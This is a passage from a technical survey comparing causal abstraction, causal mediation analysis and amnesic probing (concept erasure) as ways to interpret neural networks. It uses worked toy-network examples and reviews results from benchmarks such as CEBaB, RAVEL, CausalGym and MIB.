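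$$h' = h - \lambda\,(h \cdot u)\,u,$$

where $\lambda$ is small enough to keep the step within a fixed fraction of the average distance to those neighbours. The method repeats this many times and retrains the probe every eight rounds. The strongest version, MANCE++, first applies LEACE and then removes the main differences in how the two groups' activations vary together.

One study erased gender, sycophancy or safety from the hidden vectors of 13 language models, which gave 39 test cases. Erasure was allowed to lower accuracy on a control property by at most three percentage points. The researchers then trained a new nonlinear probe to detect the erased property and compared its accuracy with the majority rate, which is the accuracy of always guessing the most common label. The probe averaged 18.6 points above the majority rate after LEACE alone and 13.8 points above it after INLP. MANCE++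 reduced the average to zero in the 37 cases where it stayed within the three-point limit.

The gain was clearest for gender in short biographies, where the control property, profession, correlates with gender. With a five-point limit, MANCE++ reduced the probe's accuracy to chance in 12 of the 13 models, while Obliviator, the strongest earlier method, did so in none.

To test their assumption, Avitan and colleagues also ran a version that could move vectors in any direction. It left 9.8 points of leakage and stayed within the three-point limit in only 30 cases. But this version also replaced the individual step limits with one global step size, so some of the difference may come from step size rather than direction. The researchers chose the best round for each method using the same test scores they reported, which favors methods with many rounds. They judged the edited vectors only with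 probes, so they have not yet shown how a language model behaves when it continues its computation from those vectors.

### Deriving both edits from one mapping

Saillenfest (2026), in *MUtE*, treats erasure and counterfactual edits as two uses of the same function. For each value $i$ of a property, the method builds an invertible function $f_i$ that sends the vectors with that value to a shared distribution. For a vector $h$ with value $i$, the two edits are

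$$\text{erased} = f_i(h), \qquad \text{set to } j = f_j^{-1}(f_i(h)).$$

For example, suppose an activation has an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 for singular subjects, and an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2 for plural ones. A singular subject with the value 3 is one standard deviation above its group's average, so its erased value is 1. Its plural counterpart has the value 7, which is also one standard deviation above its group's average, so its erased value is also 1. The edit therefore discards the group but keeps the position within it.

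Many functions would satisfy this requirement. MUtE picks one by repeatedly rotating the vectors and reshaping each group's values on each coordinate into a normal distribution. The first round mostly moves the groups' averages together. MUtE needs a classifier to decide which function to apply to each vector, so it moves misclassified vectors in the wrong direction.

After MUtE erased gender from BERT's vectors for biographies, a nonlinear probe predicted gender no better than chance. A classifier trained on the erased vectors predicted profession with 70.2% accuracy, compared with 80.0% for the original vectors and 51% to 55% for vectors erased by two earlier nonlinear methods.

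Saillenfest tested the counterfactual edits by changing gender in 628 sentence vectors and decoding them back into text. The gender words matched the intended gender 85% of the time, compared with 46% for shifting vectors by the difference between the group averages and 65% for a more refined linear method. However, the text scored only 33 on a standard measure of word overlap with the correct rewritten biography, while the linear methods scored 60 to 61. In one example, the edit changed "he" to "she" but also moved a college from Pennsylvania to South Carolina.

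*MUtE* attributes the linear methods' high overlap to leaving too much of the text unchanged, but that explains only part of the gap. Vectors computed from correctly rewritten biographies scored 79 for overlap and had the right gender words 98% of the time, so a complete change of gender does not require as many other changes as MUtE made. In this test, MUtE changed gender more completely than the linear methods did, but it also changed more of the text that should have stayed the same.

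## Can the three methods disagree about the same network?

The three methods can give different results for the same network without any of them being wrong. Networks A and B from the first section illustrate this. Both compute $h_1 = x+y$, $h_2 = x+y+z$ and $h_3 = z$, but A outputs $h_1 + h_3$ and B outputs $h_2$.

### All three tests on networks A and B

We test the algorithm "compute $S = x+y$, then add $z$". The base input is (1, 2, 3), which gives the hidden vector (3, 6, 3) and the output 6. The source input is (4, 6, 9), which gives the hidden vector (10, 19, 9) and the output 19.

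| Test | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect of changing the input | 13 | 13 |
| Indirect effect through $h_1$ | 7 | 0 |
| Output after swapping $h_1$ (the algorithm predicts 13) | 13 | 6 |
| Output after swapping $S$ in new coordinates (the algorithm predicts 13) | 13 | 13 |
| Output on the base input after erasing $x+y$ from the whole layer (normally 6) | 12 | 12 |

For the mediation test, we copy $h_1$ from the source run, so the hidden vector becomes (10, 6, 3). Network A's output rises from 6 to 13 and network B's stays at 6. The first abstraction test uses the same swap but compares each network's output with the algorithm's prediction. $S$ is 10 on the source input and $z$ is 3 on the base input, so the prediction is 13. Network A passes and network B fails.

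For the erasure test, suppose all ten digits are equally likely and the three digits are independent. Exact linear erasure with LEACE replaces $x+y$ with its average, 9, wherever it occurs in the layer, which leaves (9, 9 + $z$, $z$). This vector no longer depends on $x$ or $y$, so no probe of any kind could recover their sum. Both networks now output 9 + $z$, which is correct only for the 10 of 100 pairs of digits where $x+y$ is 9. Accuracy falls from 100% to 10% in both, so erasure shows that both networks need $x+y$ but does not distinguish between them.

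The second abstraction test describes the layer with the coordinates $(h_1,\ h_2 - h_1,\ h_3)$. The base vector is now (3, 3, 3) and the source vector (10, 9, 9). Copying the first coordinate from the source into the base gives (10, 3, 3), which is (10, 13, 3) in the original units, and both networks output 13. If we also align $z$ with the other two coordinates together, every interchange test succeeds in both networks. This change of coordinates is linear but not a rotation, so distributed alignment search (DAS) would not find it.

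### Where the difference comes from

On every input, $h_2$ equals $h_1 + h_3$, and whenever this equation holds, A and B give the same output. Only an intervention that breaks the equation can make their outputs differ. Swapping $h_1$ alone breaks it, because 6 is not 10 + 3. The erased vector (9, 12, 3) and the vector (10, 13, 3) both satisfy the equation, so A and B give the same output as each other on each vector.

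Therefore, only the test that creates a hidden vector no input could produce can tell the networks apart. Such vectors carry the risks described in the previous section, but without them no experiment on this layer could distinguish A from B.

The results also depend on which part of the network we change. If the mediator is the whole layer, the indirect effect is 13 in both networks. If we erase $x+y$ from $h_1$ alone, A outputs 12 on the base input and B still outputs 6. Mediation and erasure both distinguish A from B at $h_1$, but neither does for the whole layer. When patching and erasure seem to disagree about a trained model, the first thing to check is whether both were applied to the same part of it.

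Mediation and abstraction can disagree even about a single unit. Network C, from the section on mediation, outputs the sum of the hidden units $2y$ and $x - y + z$. Copying the first unit's value from the source input raises it from 4 to 12 and the output from 6 to 14, so its indirect effect is 8. But if the unit had held $x+y$, the output would have been 13. The unit affects the output, but it does not have the role that the algorithm gives to $S$.

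The results are compatible because mediation tests a chosen component, erasure tests information anywhere in the layer, and abstraction tests a variable under a chosen alignment. Network B depends on $x+y$, sends nothing through $h_1$, and matches the algorithm only in coordinates we picked for that purpose.

### Comparing predictions with edited texts

Nobody can tell from a trained model's weights which answer is right, so researchers score methods against a common reference. None of the studies below directly compares all three methods, and no other study seems to.

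One kind of reference comes from changing the tested model's input. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) uses causal models for three tasks: detecting a disease from a forum post, rating a job applicant's personal statement, and predicting whether a nurse will experience violence at work. Each causal model sets values for concepts such as symptoms or education, and GPT-4o turns them into a text. To make a counterfactual, the researchers change one concept, update everything that depends on it, and have GPT-4o rewrite the text from the same template and author persona. The reference effect is the difference between the tested model's predictions for the two texts.

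One study compared eight explanation methods on five models. LEACE was the only erasure method, and it was tested only on disease detection, where the absence of a concept has a clear meaning (the patient does not have the symptom), and only with three fine-tuned models. Its average error was 0.65, where 0 is perfect. When comparing the effects of two concept changes, LEACE got the direction of the difference right 46% of the time, about as often as guessing would. The best method on the same task finds existing texts that resemble the original but have the new concept value, and uses the model's predictions for them. It had an average error of 0.36 and got the direction right 75% of the time, though its averages cover all five models.

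This is weak evidence against erasure as a test of use, because the reference measures a different change. A text about a patient without a headache still indicates that the headache is absent, whereas LEACE produces a vector from which a linear probe can't tell whether the patient has one. The symptoms in this dataset are also correlated because the disease causes them, so erasing one will partly remove others. The result does show that LEACE is a poor way to predict how a diagnosis would change if the patient's symptoms were different.

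*CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) allows a fairer test of erasure, because some of its texts leave the concept out. Crowdworkers edited 2,299 restaurant reviews to make the opinion of the food, service, ambiance or noise positive, negative or unmentioned, which produced 15,089 texts in all. The researchers then fine-tuned BERT to predict a rating from one to five stars. Removing a negative opinion of the food raised the predicted rating by 1.00 stars on average, and removing a positive one lowered it by 0.82. An erasure method should reproduce both effects, which could nearly cancel in an average over all reviews because they have opposite signs.

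The best method overall was a simple baseline that used BERT's prediction for another review with the right combination of opinions. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), the method from the original amnesic probing study, tied with this baseline on the direction of the effects but not on their size, even though INLP was not given information about which change the crowdworkers had made.

Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, found that INLP and LEACE both did better on CEBaB when the researchers replaced the concept's part of the vector with another value instead of removing it. Some of the error therefore came from erasing the concept rather than from a poor choice of directions. The researchers also used a single direction to control whether two language models produced singular or plural verbs, but the same approach did not work for grammatical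 gender in French.

Benchmarks like CEBaB, which measure reference effects by changing the input, can test whether a method predicts a model's behaviour, but even with better data they cannot settle a disagreement about how the model produces that behaviour. Networks A and B respond identically to every input, so they have the same reference effects. If we raise $x+y$ from 3 to 10 and keep $z$ at 3, both outputs rise by 7. Mediation analysis correctly gives an effect of 7 through $h_1$ in A and 0 in B, but such a benchmark would count the 0 as an error.

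### Comparing methods by swapping activations

Other benchmarks score a method by swapping the part of the network it picks out. Of these, *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to covering all three methods. It tests how Llama2-7B stores facts about cities, Nobel laureates and other entities. Each method has to find the part of a hidden vector that carries one attribute, such as a city's continent. The researchers then copy that part from one entity's vector to another's. If they copy the continent from Tokyo to Paris, the model should place Paris in Asia but still answer that people there speak French.

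The score is the average of two percentages: how often the swap changes the target attribute as intended, and how often it leaves the other attributes unchanged.

| Part of the vector swapped | Score on new entities | Score on new prompts |
|---|---|---|
| The whole vector | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Directions chosen by an erasure method | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Directions chosen by DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| DAS trained to preserve other attributes too | 60.1 | 65.6 |

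The first row is ordinary activation patching. The erasure method in the second row follows RLACE, from the previous section. An intervention that did nothing would score about 50, because it would leave every other attribute intact but never change the target. Only the two versions of DAS score clearly above that.

The comparison favours DAS because DAS is trained on the outcomes of swaps, while the erasure method is trained only on the attribute labels. The researchers also never run the model with anything erased, so they test the directions that erasure finds, not the conclusions of amnesic probing. The low score for the whole vector doesn't count against mediation analysis, because a large indirect effect doesn't imply that the vector carries only the continent.

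All five supervised methods had trouble separating a city's country from its language, and its latitude from its longitude. The methods had different training objectives, so the difficulty probably comes from the model or from how closely the attributes are related, rather than from any one method.

*CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) compared ways of choosing a single direction on 29 grammar tasks. In one task, the model should continue "The author near the senators" with "is", and with "are" if the subject is "authors". The researchers swapped the activations' values along one direction between the two sentences and measured the change in the log odds of the two continuations. In the one-billion-parameter Pythia model, directions from DAS scored 10.74 and those from a linear probe scored 3.66. The difference between the two groups' average activations, which is the direction that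 mean projection erases, scored 3.17. Random directions scored only 0.03, so the directions that a probe or an eraser finds can influence the output.

They then checked how much of each score came from the method's own flexibility. In a control task, the swap had to make the model produce "dog" or "give" instead of the grammatical continuations. After they subtracted the control scores, DAS scored 3.34, the probe 4.24 and the difference in averages 3.09. The probe's score rose because its directions sometimes had negative effects on the control task. The probe scored higher than DAS in every model with at least 160 million weights. The ranking therefore depends on whether we correct for what each method can achieve with arbitrary outputs.

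*MIB: A Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) covers patching and alignment in separate tracks and does not include amnesic probing. In the patching track, methods rank the connections between components, many of them by indirect effect. The score measures how far a model that keeps only the top-ranked connections departs from the full model's behaviour, averaged over many circuit sizes, so zero is perfect. On indirect object identification, measuring each connection's effect exactly scored 0.02 in GPT-2 small but 0.49 in Qwen-2.5 0.5B, where a fast approximation scored 0.01. The researchers suggest that they ran the exact method on too few examples because it is so slow, and that effects measured one at a time may not predict what happens when many connections change together.

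The alignment track mostly uses interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), so its scores cannot be compared with those of the patching track, but it includes whole-vector swaps alongside DAS. For multiple-choice questions, the hypothesis is that a model works out the position of the correct option and then looks up its letter. The test uses a source question with different letters and a different correct position. The model should choose the base question's letter at the source's correct position if a swap transfers the position, or the source question's letter if it transfers the answer.

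In Gemma-2 2B, on easy science questions, copying the whole vector transferred the answer 100% of the time at the best layer, compared with 94% for DAS. For the position, copying the whole vector worked 74% of the time and DAS 88%. Copying the whole vector is therefore enough to show where the answer passes through the model, but DAS is better at isolating the position, which is the earlier step.

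No method found good evidence for a "carry the one" variable in two-digit addition. The best IIA for DAS was 35% in Gemma-2 2B and 65% in Llama-3.1 8B. The models may not have such a variable, or they may store it non-linearly. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that, in a competition based on this benchmark, methods with non-linear components substantially improved scores in the alignment track. Those scores are harder to interpret because a sufficiently flexible map can make almost any algorithm fit.

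### Patching and alignment on the same grammar tasks

*Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (Kumon and Yanaka, 2026) reports conflicting results from activation patching and DAS in the same billion-weight Pythia model. The study used sentences such as "The man knows who the teacher liked", in which "who" is the object of "liked" and no other object may follow. With patching, the same few attention heads in the middle layers stood out across seven constructions of this kind. When the researchers used DAS to find one direction in each layer's attention output, the scores were lower, especially in the early and middle layers. Someone who used only DAS would have concluded that the later layers play a larger part.

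A lower score for DAS is unsurprising in itself, because DAS replaces the activation along only one direction, while patching replaces the whole output. DAS also failed to generalise to sentences with new words and a new template, which is a more serious problem. The patching results hardly changed on those sentences, but patching involves no training and so cannot overfit.

As a separate check, Kumon and Yanaka amplified three of the heads patching had identified and tested the model on a standard set of grammatical and ungrammatical sentence pairs. Accuracy rose or stayed the same on related constructions, and also rose on several other kinds of grammar, so the heads probably have a more general function. The check supports the locations patching found, but it does not show that amplifying the components DAS favoured would have worked less well.

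The two approaches also led to different accounts of how the model learns such constructions. Arora and colleagues, who used DAS and probes, concluded that the mechanism emerges in distinct stages, as new word positions begin to carry the information. Kumon and Yanaka found that patching scores rose steadily over training, and faster for common constructions than for rare ones. These findings may be compatible, because the studies used different sentences, and a steady rise at one position does not rule out another position suddenly starting to carry the information. Kumon and Yanaka also examined only six points in training, so they could have missed abrupt changes between them.

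Applying DAS to individual attention heads instead of a layer's combined attention output removed part of the disagreement about location. The results then looked much more like those from patching, though DAS still scored lower on new sentences and slightly overestimated the role of the later layers.

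## How do the methods' assumptions about causal structure differ?

Copying $h_1$ between inputs distinguishes network A from network B, but erasing $x+y$ from the whole layer does not, because the two experiments divide the network into different variables. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues make such differences explicit by describing each method as a test of a small high-level causal model. They argue that mediation analysis, erasure, path patching, circuit analysis and several other techniques are all special cases of causal abstraction.

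The smallest high-level model contains only an input and an output. Every network has an exact abstraction of this kind, and A and B share the same one because both compute $x+y+z$. We need at least one variable between the input and the output to distinguish the two networks, and the methods differ in what that variable stands for.

### Mediation as a three-variable model

For mediation analysis, the high-level model has an input, a mediator and an output. We choose a hidden vector as the mediator and eliminate the rest of the network by substitution. In network A, with $h_1$ as the mediator $M$, substituting $h_3 = z$ gives

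$$M = x+y, \qquad o = M + z.$$

The output depends on the mediator and also directly on the input, through $z$. If we take $h_1$ and $h_3$ together as the mediator, the output is the sum of their values, so the direct edge from input to output disappears. This leaves a chain from input to mediator to output.

According to Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, a hidden vector completely mediates the effect of the input exactly when the model has no direct edge from the input to the output. Changing the input from (1, 2, 3) to (4, 5, 6) raises the output by 9. Copying only $h_1$ from the run on (4, 5, 6) into the run on (1, 2, 3) raises the output by 6, while copying both $h_1$ and $h_3$ raises it by the full 9.

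*Comparing Causal Frameworks* (Ibeling and Icard, 2023) relates missing edges to the exclusion restriction, an assumption that researchers in medicine and economics often need. In a trial where some patients ignore their prescriptions, it means that the prescription affects health only through the treatment a patient actually takes. Researchers usually have to assume this about patients, but they can test the corresponding assumption in a network.

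The test has to cover every change of input. If only $x$ changes, from 1 to 4, copying $h_1$ in network A accounts for the whole effect of 3, even though $z$ has a direct edge to the output. Similarly, when prompts differ in only one word, a component can mediate the whole effect of changing that word without being a complete mediator for the task.

Even a test on all inputs covers only the mediator values that some input produces. Suppose we change network A so that it adds $x$ to its output whenever $h_1$ exceeds 18, which never happens on a real input. Then $h_1$ and $h_3$ together still carry every total effect, but setting $h_1$ to 25 makes the output depend directly on $x$. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues define an edge by all possible settings, so by their definition this network has a direct edge from $x$ to the output that no swap between real inputs would reveal.

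Substitution always produces a valid abstraction, whichever hidden vector we choose. In network B, for example, it gives $M = x+y$ and $o = x+y+z$, with no edge from the mediator to the output. An experiment can refute the claim that an edge is missing, but not the three-variable model. The algorithm "compute $S = x+y$, then add $z$" is easier to refute, because it specifies a function for every variable before anyone looks inside the network.

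Some networks are designed without a direct edge from input to output. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (2026) describes one whose input can affect the output only through a layer of concept representations, so the direct effect is zero. Because the architecture guarantees complete mediation, this mediation is not evidence that the representations mean what their labels suggest.

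### Erasure as a switch

For erasure, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues use a model in which the output has two separate causes: the input $x$ and a switch $E$, which is 1 if the researcher has erased the concept and 0 otherwise. Let $N(x)$ be the network's normal output and $A_C(x)$ the degraded output we expect once concept $C$ is gone. The output function is

$$F(x, E) = \begin{cases} A_C(x) & \text{if } E = 1 \text{ and } A_C \text{ is defined for } x,\\ N(x) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

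If we erase $x+y$ from the whole layer in network A, for example, $N(x)$ is $x+y+z$ and $A_C(x)$ is $9+z$.

Researchers have to specify the degraded behaviour in advance. Otherwise any ablation would pass, because they could define $A_C$ as whatever the damaged network produced. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues give the example of erasing "dog" from an image-captioning model, which should make its captions for images of dogs inaccurate. The second line of the function requires captions for all other images to stay the same.

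Amnesic probing does not fit the switch model exactly, because the prediction that accuracy will fall does not specify an output for each input. When Elazar and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from BERT, for example, nobody could have predicted which wrong words it would output. We could classify every output as "right" or "wrong" and predict "wrong" for every input, but BERT still got many words right. The switch model also cannot represent the random-direction and gold-label controls, which are needed to interpret an amnesic probing result.

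Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues point out that the model has no variable for the concept. They conclude that ablation can test whether a network uses a concept but does not characterise how. In the addition example, the algorithm's variable $S$ has 19 possible values, from 0 to 18, so we can work out what should happen if $S$ were 10. The switch has only the values "intact" and "erased". A detailed $A_C$ recovers some of the missing information, because we can tell from an output of $9+z$ that $z$ still contributes as usual, which we cannot tell from a fall in accuracy to 10%.

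A researcher can give the concept its own variable by extending the causal model beyond the network. For the restaurant reviews in CEBaB, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues treat food quality as a cause of the review, which causes the network's activations and predicted rating. This model defines the effect of food quality on the predicted rating. But the intervention then changes the text rather than editing the hidden vector directly, so it doesn't test where or how the network uses the concept.

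Treating erasure as a single switch also hides differences between erasure methods. In a similar example from Ibeling and Icard, researchers can merge aspirin doses of 300, 400, 500 and 600 mg into the single value "took aspirin" only if all four have the same effect on each patient. Erasure methods don't meet the equivalent condition. For example, erasing dependency labels from BERT did far more damage with INLP than with mean projection or LEACE. "Erased" is therefore a well-defined value only when the method is specified.

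### Why the switch is not a constructive abstraction

Constructive abstraction requires each high-level variable to depend on its own separate group of low-level variables. The map that Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues define breaks this rule because it includes a high-level variable, the switch, that is 0 when the hidden vector is the one that the current input normally produces and 1 otherwise. The switch depends on both the hidden vector and the input, but the input already belongs to another high-level variable's group.

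For example, suppose we erase $x+y$ from $h_1$ alone in network A, which sets $h_1$ to 9 on every input. On (1, 2, 3), a value of 9 means we edited the unit, but on (4, 5, 6) it is the normal value. So no function of $h_1$ alone can give the state of the switch. The switch model can still be an exact transformation of the network, which is all that Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues claim, but it can't be a constructive abstraction under this map.

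Even the exact transformation fails on (4, 5, 6). The researcher has turned the switch on, but the erasure leaves $h_1$ unchanged, so the map assigns the value "off". This rarely matters in a large network, because an erasure there will nearly always move the vector at least slightly.

A more serious problem is that the map turns the switch on for any hidden vector that doesn't match the input, including vectors with random directions removed and vectors copied from another sentence. The switch means "concept erased" only because the researcher allows no intervention on the hidden vector other than the erasure.

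We can repair the model by adding the switch to the low-level system as a variable that determines whether the eraser runs. The switch then has a separate cell, and if the outputs match, the high-level model is a constructive abstraction of the network and eraser combined. But the new variable is part of the experimental setup, whereas $S$ in the algorithm is supposed to describe something the network itself computes.

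Erasure also requires a broader definition of intervention, because an erased vector still varies with the input, whereas an interchange intervention fixes a hidden vector at a particular value. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues therefore introduce "interventionals", which turn the old function for a variable into a new one. To behave like ordinary interventions, interventionals that target different variables must give the same result in either order.

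Erasing one property causes no difficulty here, but erasing two from the same vector can. Suppose one property lies along the direction (1, 0) and another along (1, 1), and the hidden vector is (2, 4). Removing the first direction and then the second gives (0, 4) and then (−2, 2). The opposite order gives (−1, 1) and then (0, 1). If each erasure removes one direction, a model with a separate switch for each property works only if the two directions are perpendicular. Otherwise the researcher has to erase both properties together.

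### Is mediation analysis a special case of abstraction?

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues prove that causal abstraction covers mediation analysis, but the result holds only for complete mediation, and not for mediator values that no input produces. Most mediation studies measure partial effects. Vig and colleagues, for example, found that in most GPT-2 models more of the gender effect passed through the attention heads than around them. A causal graph can include a direct edge for the part of the effect that bypasses the mediator, but it doesn't show how large that part is.

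Asiaee separates the claim that a simpler model reproduces a network's behaviour from the claim that a component has an effect, which involves no second model. Patching studies often report a component's effect as the share of the clean behaviour that it restores:

$$\Delta = \frac{g_{\text{patched}} - g_{\text{corrupted}}}{g_{\text{clean}} - g_{\text{corrupted}}},$$

where $g$ is a score for the behaviour, such as the gap between two answers. If we treat (4, 5, 6) as the clean input to network A and (1, 2, 3) as the corrupted one, restoring $h_1$ gives (12 − 6)/(15 − 6), or two thirds. A yes-or-no abstraction can express only that this is less than 1.

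Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues also give a graded definition, which measures how much the results at the two levels differ and summarises the differences over many interventions. To apply it to an incomplete mediator, we need a function that predicts the output from the mediator alone. In network A, $h_1 = 9$ occurs with every output from 9 to 18, depending on $z$, so we have to choose which output the function predicts for it. If we choose the average, 13.5, the patched output of 12 is off by 1.5.

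If we instead compare the patched output with the source run's output of 15, the difference is 3. This is the total effect minus the pure indirect effect, a quantity that *Causal mediation analysis with one or multiple mediators* (2025) calls the total direct effect. A graded comparison can therefore reproduce a mediation effect, but only if we choose the comparison for that purpose.

The methods also differ in how they average effects. Suppose the direct effect is +3 for half of the input pairs and −3 for the other half. The average direct effect is zero, although the direct edge matters for every pair. A measure based on distances would give 3. The signed average is needed to tell whether a component shifts a model's answers in one direction overall, but it can't show that the edge is missing. The graded definition also allows a signed average, but the result is then a measure from mediation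 analysis rather than a measure of how well a simpler model fits.

The split between direct and indirect effects also depends on which variables the causal model includes. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) illustrates this with a classifier of face images. If "young" is the only concept in the causal model, its whole effect on the prediction counts as direct. Adding grey hair and glasses makes part of the effect indirect. If we could add every visible sign of age, the direct effect would be zero. The total effect is the same in all three causal models.

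Englberger and Dhami (2025), in *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified*, propose an alternative to constructive abstraction as a common language. Their framework is built from category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies structures through the maps between them. It generalises earlier definitions of causal abstraction, and they discuss how circuit analysis and sparse autoencoders fit into it.

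### Starting from mediators instead

Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues organise the field around mediators. They see the aim of interpretability as extracting causal graphs that show how a network's intermediate computations mediate its outputs. The basic measurement is how much a score changes when the researcher replaces a mediator's value with one taken from another input, from noise or from a constant.

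Erasure fits this description too. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues say it aims to make the concept's indirect effect on the model's behaviour zero for all inputs. In network A, with $z$ fixed at 3, raising $x+y$ from 3 to 9 normally raises the output from 6 to 12. After we erase $x+y$ from the layer, the output is 12 in both cases, so the effect is zero.

With this approach, the choice of replacement value affects which neurons we find. If we replace a neuron's value on "The key" with its value on "The keys", we find only neurons that respond to the change in grammatical number. If we replace it with a constant, we find any neuron that influences the verb. These might include a neuron that detects the word "dog", because removing it could make "is" less likely after "The dog", even though we learn nothing general about agreement from it. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues therefore describe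 swaps between inputs as precise but likely to miss relevant components, and constants as less likely to miss them but less precise.

Patching and ablation both replace a component's value, but they can lead to opposite conclusions about the same component. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that they measure different quantities. It constructs pairs of inputs for which patching any one of several components is enough to produce a behaviour, but removing any one of them does not eliminate it. Calling a component a mediator is therefore ambiguous unless the researcher says what replaced its value.

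Researchers who start from mediators can easily explore a network without a hypothesis, and can compare neurons, attention heads and directions by the same standards. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues propose four standards: how little of the network an explanation needs, how many inputs it covers, how little unrelated behaviour it affects, and how closely it matches the original model.

Constructive abstraction requires researchers to start with a hypothesis, and a poor result doesn't show how to improve that hypothesis. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues give the example of a network trained on the board game Othello. Researchers first assumed that it tracked which squares held black pieces and which held white ones. Others later found that it tracked "my pieces" and "the opponent's pieces", so its representation changed with every turn. A failed test of the black-and-white hypothesis would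 not have pointed to this alternative.

It is harder to express what a component's value stands for and how several steps combine in terms of mediators. For example, the unit $2y$ in network C can have the same indirect effect as $h_1$ in network A, but an abstraction distinguishes them because $S$ must behave like $x+y$ on every pair of inputs. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues acknowledge the need for this test by using interchange intervention accuracy as their standard for verifying a hypothesis about a mechanism. They include the abstraction test in a framework built on mediation, while Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues do the reverse.

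### The assumptions side by side

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that researchers should state the exact quantity they want to know, the interventions they use to measure it, and which hypotheses the evidence can't tell apart. They apply this to circuits found by ablation, where the evidence shows that a particular ablation changes behaviour on the tested prompts, but not that the circuit is the only place the behaviour could be located.

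The table compares the three methods in similar terms.

| | Constructive abstraction | Causal mediation analysis | Amnesic probing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph | The graph of a proposed algorithm | Input, mediator and output, with a possible direct edge | Input and an on/off switch, both leading to the output |
| Source of the variables | The algorithm, matched to the network by an alignment map | The network's components, or directions found by another method | Labels for a property, and the experiment itself |
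| Usual intervention | Copy the value of an aligned part from another input | Copy a component's value from another input | Remove the property from a hidden vector |
| Contrast | The network's output and the algorithm's prediction | The output with the mediator's old and new values | Behaviour before and after erasure, compared with controls |
| Assumption about encoding | Each variable has its own part of the network in the permitted coordinates | None for whole components; for directions, that the search found the right ones | The eraser can find the property in every form the model uses |
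| Strongest conclusion | On the tested inputs, the aligned part affects the output as the algorithm's variable should | The mediator carries a measured share of a particular input change's effect | The model's behaviour depends on the erased information at that layer |

The assumptions about encoding matter most when a network stores a property non-linearly. In the earlier example, where a later layer recovers the property by multiplying two activations, LEACE changes nothing, so amnesic probing would find no effect. A swap along any single direction gives the wrong answer for some pairs, so a one-dimensional alignment would fail too. Patching the whole vector always transfers the property, however the network encodes it, but also transfers everything else in the vector.
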